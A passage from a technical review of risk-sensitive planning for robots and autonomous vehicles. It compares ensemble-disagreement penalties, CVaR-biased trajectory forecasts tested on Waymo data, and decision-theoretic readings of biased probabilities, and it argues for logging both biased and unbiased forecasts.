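Penalising disagreement did not reduce collisions and may have increased them. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative. Once the robot had detected a moving obstacle, the models could predict its path, so they agreed. They disagreed more in open areas with little data. The penalty steered the robot away from these areas and sometimes into narrow gaps between obstacles.

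The evidence that disagreement failed as a safety signal is stronger than the evidence that it caused harm. Each percentage comes from 200 episodes, so the rise from 26% to 34% could be partly chance. The 26% baseline is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results, in which the planner collided in 12%, 14%, 18% or 38% of episodes depending on the model. At weight 5, the planner collided in 14% of episodes with the learned collision predictor and 34% with disagreement, a difference too large to be chance.

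Part of the difference between the risk terms follows from the design. Without a risk term, the planner has no penalty for collisions. The three successful terms give it information about where obstacles are or which actions have led to collisions, and disagreement provides neither.

The penalty that Wang tested inside a planner depends on how far apart the predicted states are, whether or not the difference affects the value. The reweighting in 1R2R counts the spread only to the extent that it changes the value, which K represents in the formula. If the models predict different positions for the robot in an empty area, those positions have similar values and K is close to 0. Next to an obstacle, a small spread can include both a safe position and a collision, so the effect on the value is large. The reweighting should therefore avoid some of the failure that Wang found, provided that the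 value estimates reflect collisions accurately, which requires enough collisions or near misses in the records.

Both approaches fail if all the models make the same wrong prediction. The networks in an ensemble learn from the same records, so they can all fail to predict the same danger, and reweighting their samples cannot add it. Rigter acknowledges that ensembles may underestimate epistemic uncertainty and that 1R2R may then enter regions where its model is very inaccurate. Using more networks is not a simple remedy, since with 15 networks instead of five, the worst-10% scores of the walking robot in wind were about the same or lower on all six datasets.

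Wang limits the finding to tasks in which the robot cannot observe everything that matters and a small change of path can cause a collision. In fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics, Wang expects penalties on disagreement to work better. The standard robot benchmarks are closer to these fully observed tasks, so 1R2R's good results on them do not conflict with the study. Driving near pedestrians is closer to Wang's task, because the car cannot observe what they intend to do.

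The tests of 1R2R also provide little evidence about robustness to changed conditions, because Rigter and colleagues evaluated every policy in the environment that had produced its records. They did not, for instance, train a policy on records from moderate wind and test it in strong wind. The formula for CVaR gives some reason to expect protection, since a policy that avoids widely spread outcomes leaves more room for error, but the tests did not measure this.

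Wang recommends measuring how well a risk signal predicts collisions in held-out data before using the signal. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.60 and the learned collision predictor scored 0.97. The check requires recorded failures, and a dataset from a careful hospital or driver may contain very few.

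## Recorded traffic and how to read a biased forecast

Recorded traffic makes it possible to test a biased predictor on real drivers, whose movements vary far more than those of one simulated pedestrian. Nishimura and colleagues tested theirs on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using scenes in which two road users interact. They chose one at random to stand in for the self-driving car (the "ego vehicle") and forecast the other's path. The predictor also received the map and the past movements of other road users nearby.

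### Errors that cancel on average

| Risk level | Final position error, best of 16 forecasts | Final position error, single forecast | Mean error in risk | Mean absolute error in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased predictor | 3.82 | 13.06 | – | – |
| All outcomes | 3.81 | 13.07 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Worst 70% | 4.32 | 11.89 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Worst 50% | 5.32 | 12.05 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Worst 20% | 7.78 | 13.53 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
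| Worst 5% | 10.13 | 15.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Worst case | 11.58 | 16.29 | −0.22 | 0.60 |

The position error is the distance between the forecast and recorded positions at the end of the forecast, presumably in metres. The risk columns compare the average cost of four biased forecasts with the risk estimated from many unbiased ones.

The best-of-16 position error rises from 3.82 to 10.13 at the worst-5% setting. A working bias should raise this error, because most recorded drivers did nothing dangerous. The error of a single forecast falls slightly at first, probably because the bias also narrows the spread of the forecasts, so one random sample lands closer to the centre.

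The biased predictor's mean error in risk stayed near zero down to the worst 5%, which is the method's strongest result on real data. Its error was small regardless of the number of samples, whereas risk estimates from a few unbiased samples were systematically too low.

But the mean hides large errors in individual scenes. At the worst-5% setting, overestimates contribute 0.23 to the average and underestimates 0.20, so the two nearly cancel. A car deals with one scene at a time, so it doesn't benefit from the cancellation. In the simulated street, the mean absolute error at the same setting was only 0.01.

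The results table gives no average risk for comparison, so it is hard to judge how bad 0.43 is. The cost formula in the paper's appendix cannot exceed 1. Guessing 0.5 for every scene would therefore never be off by more than 0.5, yet the mean absolute error at the worst-case setting is 0.60. Either the researchers scaled the cost differently for this test, or the estimates for single scenes are very poor.

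At the worst-case setting, the predictor also underestimates risk by 0.22 on average. The average cost can equal the worst cost only if every sampled path is as bad as the worst one, so any remaining spread leads to an underestimate.

All these errors are relative to the risk computed from the unbiased predictor, not to what happened on the road. If that predictor underestimates how often drivers cut across a junction, both risk estimates are too low, and the error can still be zero.

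### Wrong paths and impossible paths

In this test, the network that sets the bias received the ego vehicle's past path but not its future one, so it had to predict where the vehicle was going. The recorded future path would have revealed part of the answer, since a driver who braked probably had someone in front.

In one scene from the paper, the guess about the ego vehicle's path was wrong. The biased forecasts showed motion that would have been dangerous for a vehicle going straight ahead, but the ego vehicle took another path. A planner would have received a warning about a collision it was not heading for, and perhaps none about a danger on its actual path. Wrong guesses may also explain part of the absolute error, because the risk depends on where the ego vehicle goes. A planner that proposes its own paths can supply them to the forecaster without revealing what actually happens next.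 Nishimura and colleagues name this as future work.

In several other scenes, the biased forecasts reached a high cost through unrealistic movements. The base predictor had not learned to follow lanes, and the bias made its mistakes more frequent. Suppose 1% of the base predictor's samples show a car crossing a kerb into the ego vehicle in a way no real car could. At the worst-5% setting, a biased forecast from the CVaR set can raise this share to 20%. A planner that computes CVaR from unbiased samples has the same problem, because the impossible path makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of its samples, but the biased forecast makes the mistake easy to see.

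Nishimura and colleagues expect a better base predictor to help, although the desirable improvements conflict. A predictor that fits the data more tightly would keep the biased forecasts close to real behaviour, while a more diverse one would include more of the bad outcomes. The predictor also forecasts one road user at a time, so it ignores the chance that others will act to avoid a collision. The researchers say this makes the forecasts too pessimistic.

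Realism is not a reliable sign of a useful forecast. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that generate a video of each action's outcome and choose the best. It measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and 1 for an average random one. In a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table, 22% of decisions passed a test based on the model's error and how well the training data covered the actions. These had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22% of decisions with the best image quality had higher regret than the rest, at 0.49 compared with 0.26.

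Kim and colleagues also compared pessimistic decision rules with repairs to the model and its data. Pessimistic rules were the strongest baselines, but the repairs lowered regret by a further 10% to 25%, given the same data. Kim and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. None of their models was deliberately biased towards danger, but the result suggests that engineers should not use pessimism instead of fixing a bad predictor.

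### Why recordings cannot show who was safer

No planner acted on the biased Waymo forecasts, so the test could not measure collisions. Nishimura and colleagues acknowledge that using recorded data limits what they can say about safety.

Letting a planner choose paths and comparing them with the recording would help only a little. If the car slows down, the driver behind may brake or overtake, but a recorded driver does not react. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that such tests evaluate a planner only in situations the original driver got into, not in those its own decisions would create. They can also penalise a sensible alternative for differing from the recording. The survey treats scores from recordings as proxy evidence. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Dauner and colleagues, which found that errors against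 a recorded path do not predict how well a planner drives when its actions affect what happens next.

Replaying recorded traffic makes it especially hard to measure how much progress a vehicle gives up by driving cautiously. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway roadworks, points out that replay fixes how far the vehicle travels, so it cannot show a trade-off between progress and safety. In a simulator that reacted to the vehicle, two planners had overall scores within 0.02 of each other, but one drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions.

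### A robot among five people

In their 2020 paper, Nishimura and colleagues tested direct risk optimisation on a physical robot, running the planner that minimises entropic risk in a room with five people. The people walked at normal speed between assigned positions and did not know the robot's exact goal. The planner used 30 forecasts for each person and replanned every tenth of a second. A motion capture system supplied all the positions, so the test did not include perception errors.

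The researchers compared σ = 0, which is risk-neutral, with σ = 1. They tried two unbiased predictors at each setting. One ignored the robot, and the other took the robot's candidate movements as input and could forecast how people would react.

With the predictor that ignored the robot, the robot was unsafe at σ = 0 and too conservative at σ = 1. With the predictor that included people's reactions, the robot had no collisions at either setting, and σ = 1 gave the best average performance and the least variation in the closest distance to a person. Each combination had only five runs, and ten runs without a collision are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate of up to 26% per run. Improving the predictor seems to have mattered at least as much as the risk measure.

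A larger simulation used recordings of three real crowds, with 100 runs at each setting. Raising σ from 0 to 1 reduced the standard deviation of the closest distance by 11%, 12% and 24% in the three crowds. In the densest crowd, with 36 to 54 people present at any time, the risk-sensitive robot could not get close to its goal. The recorded pedestrians did not react to the robot, so the simulation cannot show whether real people would have made room for it.

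The researchers also simulated a robot and one person whose paths crossed. A higher σ made the robot more likely to let the person go first. Changing the cost function instead, by making the collision penalty higher or wider, increased the distance between them but had no consistent effect on who went first.

### What a biased probability means

An engineer who finds a 50% forecast of a slow pedestrian can see which danger made the car slow down. In one of the Waymo scenes, the biased forecasts show the other vehicle turning towards the ego vehicle, so the danger is clear without further analysis. An online planner that computes CVaR could provide a similar explanation, because it already has to find the worst samples and can save them. A trained policy usually provides neither a forecast nor a list of bad outcomes, because its caution is encoded in its weights.

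However, the 50% forecast no longer estimates how often pedestrians are slow. A calibrated predictor's 50% forecasts come true about half the time, but only 5% of pedestrians in the example are slow. This makes it harder to check whether the predictor is outdated. If the share of slow pedestrians rises to 15%, the engineer can see from new records that a 5% forecast is too low and that the predictor needs retraining. A 50% forecast was already too high and still is, so the same check gives the engineer no new reason to retrain.

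An engineer cannot always recover the original probability from a biased forecast. For plan A and the worst 10%, dividing the biased 50% by ten recovers the original 5%. But any original probability of 10% or more becomes 100%, so a forecast of 100% could come from 10% or from 40%. The engineer could undo an exact exponential tilt using its λ and the cost of every outcome, but a trained network does not provide a λ.

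The forecast also depends on the cost function. The collision cost that Nishimura and colleagues used depends only on relative position and velocity. A child and a lorry moving in the same way therefore have the same cost, which gives no basis for exaggerating one danger more than the other. If the company later adds the severity of injuries to the cost and retrains the bias, the forecasts will change even though nobody has learned anything new about how children or lorries move.

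Other components can go wrong if they treat the biased forecast as an ordinary one. Suppose the true chance of a slow pedestrian is 0.5%, and a predictor biased to match CVaR over the worst 10% reports 5%. If an emergency braking system takes the 5% as the true chance and applies its own CVaR over the worst 10%, it acts as if the chance were 50%. This is as cautious as applying CVaR over the worst 1% to the true chance.

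Updating an already biased forecast with new observations causes a different error, so the bias should come after the update. Suppose the unbiased forecast again gives a 5% chance of a slow pedestrian, and the car's tracking system observes a movement ten times as likely from a fast pedestrian as from a slow one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a slow pedestrian falls to 0.5%. Plan A's CVaR over the worst 10% is then 5.2, lower than plan B's cost of 8, so the car can keep going. If the tracking system starts from the biased 50%, the same observation lowers the chance only to 9.1%, and the risk-neutral planner still slows down.

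### Finding the source of an error

Several mistakes can lead to the same collision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, distinguishes an omitted hazard from an underestimated cost. If the cost function omits a hazard, the planner evaluates plans incorrectly even when every prediction is right. If the cost function includes the hazard but the predictor underestimates it, the fault usually lies in the predictor.

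They treat the choice of risk measure as another possible source of error, because a planner with accurate predictions and a complete cost function can still combine the costs in a way that does not match the safety requirement.

A biased predictor makes these errors harder to separate. For plan A, a forecast of 10% slow pedestrians could come from an original estimate of 1% and the worst-10% setting, or from an estimate of 5% and the worst-50% setting. If 5% of pedestrians are slow, the 1% estimate is a prediction error, but the engineer cannot find it from the 10% forecast alone. When an online planner optimises risk directly, the log records the original estimate and the risk level separately.

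Wang and colleagues also warn that risk estimates can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for the plans a planner selects, because a planner tends to pick plans whose risk is underestimated by chance. Suppose ten plans are equally risky and the errors in their estimated risks are independent and normally distributed around zero. On average, the lowest estimate is then too low by nearly twice the mean absolute error. This problem affects both approaches, and the mean error of 0.03 on the Waymo data does not measure it, because no planner selected those paths.

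### Pessimists and risk-averse planners

The classical case for separating probability from utility comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. Probabilities then represent the person's beliefs, while utilities represent how much each consequence matters to them and account for any aversion to risk.

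Entropic risk fits this scheme because it ranks plans in the same order as the expected value of exp(σC), so the forecast can stay at 5% while σ determines the utility. The threshold t in the CVaR formula can differ from plan to plan, so CVaR does not fit the scheme, and no single utility function reproduces its ranking for every set of plans.

Savage's separation assumes that a consequence has the same value whichever event occurs. Without this assumption, choices alone do not determine beliefs. Suppose one planner has the 50% forecast and the usual costs, while another has the 5% forecast but multiplies every cost by 10 when the pedestrian is slow and by 0.526 when the pedestrian is fast. Both calculate 50 for plan A, 8 for plan B and 6 for plan C. They agree on every other plan too, because 0.05 × 10 and 0.95 × 0.526 both equal 0.5, so their choices do not show which planner has the pessimistic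 forecast.

If the costs are known and do not change in this way, simple bets can reveal a fixed bias. Suppose one bet costs 1 if the pedestrian is slow and another costs 1 if the pedestrian is fast. A risk-neutral planner with a fixed 50% forecast is indifferent between them. A planner that has the 5% forecast and minimises CVaR over the worst 10% assigns a risk of 0.5 to the first bet and 1 to the second, so it prefers the first.

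A plan-conditioned predictor removes even this difference. It forecasts 50% slow pedestrians for the bet that loses on a slow one and 0% for the other, so the risk-neutral planner also calculates 0.5 and 1. With an exact bias for every option, its choices always match those of the CVaR planner, and an engineer can tell the two planners apart only by looking inside the system. Nishimura and colleagues suggest reading their biased forecast as a model of subjective probability. That interpretation suits a fixed forecast, but a forecast that changes with the option being considered is not one set of beliefs in Savage's sense.

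They also contrast their method with prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, people give unlikely extreme outcomes, good or bad, more weight than their probability justifies. With the typical values estimated there, a 5% chance of the worst loss gets a weight of about 11%, and a 5% chance of the best gain gets about 13%. A cost-based bias exaggerates only unlikely bad outcomes and makes unlikely good outcomes even less likely. It is also a design choice rather than a description of how people behave.

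Prospect theory distinguishes decision weights from beliefs, since a person can know that the chance of a loss is 5% and still give it more weight in a decision. Engineers could usefully borrow this distinction by calling the biased numbers "decision weights" and reserving the word "probability" for the unbiased forecast.

### Keeping both forecasts

The obvious remedy is to keep both the biased and the unbiased forecasts. The planner uses the biased one, and the tracking system and other components use the unbiased one. Engineers can compare the unbiased forecast with what people did, and record the risk level and cost function version with every biased forecast.

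The 2022 method makes it easy to keep an unbiased forecast alongside the biased one, because adding the bias leaves the original predictor unchanged. The biased network could even supply both forecasts, since its position errors on the Waymo data almost equal those of the unbiased predictor when the risk level covers all outcomes. The extra forecasts take some computation, but those used only for checking can be made after the trip. An engineer can then draw thousands of unbiased samples, calculate the CVaR and compare it with the average cost of the biased forecasts. This would find the scenes where the bias was wrong, but not the errors that both forecasts share.

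With a plan-conditioned predictor, the log must also include forecasts for rejected plans. If the car chose plan B, the forecast for plan B doesn't explain the choice, because slowing down has a cost of 8 whatever the pedestrian does. The car chose plan B because of the 50% forecast for plan A.

Some recent systems keep one traffic forecast and estimate the risk of each candidate plan separately. *CorrRisk-WM* (Guo and Langari, 2026), tested on 29,176 Waymo scenes, predicts how traffic will develop, then estimates for each candidate path the probability that another road user will enter the space around it or come within a set distance. Engineers can compare these probabilities with recorded events, although the reported score measures how well the model ranks cases by risk, not whether events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. *RiskWorld* (2026) also uses one forecast for all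 candidates and reports that each additional candidate needs little extra computation. *CorrRisk-WM* assumes other road users do not react to the chosen path, and *RiskWorld* leaves such reactions to future work.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* applies risk aversion to the cost of each step and also leaves the forecast unchanged. Its method represents the planner's belief as a finite set of possible states, called particles. The paper proves error bounds that do not get worse as the risk level becomes stricter, because the CVaR of a step can be computed exactly once the particles are fixed. The bounds therefore do not account for a danger that no particle represents.

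*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) uses simulations of damaged walking robots to measure the benefit of keeping predictions separate from caution. On each mission, a robot could take one of three routes or decline. One system learned which route to choose, while others predicted whether the robot could complete each route and how long it would take. Iqbal and Kumar then adjusted every system to choose infeasible routes on at most 5% of missions on average. The four-legged robot declined about 32% of missions with the system that learned the choice and 7% to 8% with the systems that made predictions. For the humanoid robot, the figures were 57% and 35% to 36%.

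The predictions helped because they let a planner switch to a safer route when its preferred one became too risky, whereas the learned choice could only be accepted or declined. Training the learned choice with a fixed penalty for infeasible routes closed much of the gap, but the best penalty changed with the risk limit, while the predictive model needed only a new safety margin. These results come from combining recorded outcomes on separate stretches of terrain, not from complete journeys.

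Iqbal and Kumar point out that a policy could instead take the risk limit as an input, as the 2022 biased predictor does, but they did not test such a policy.
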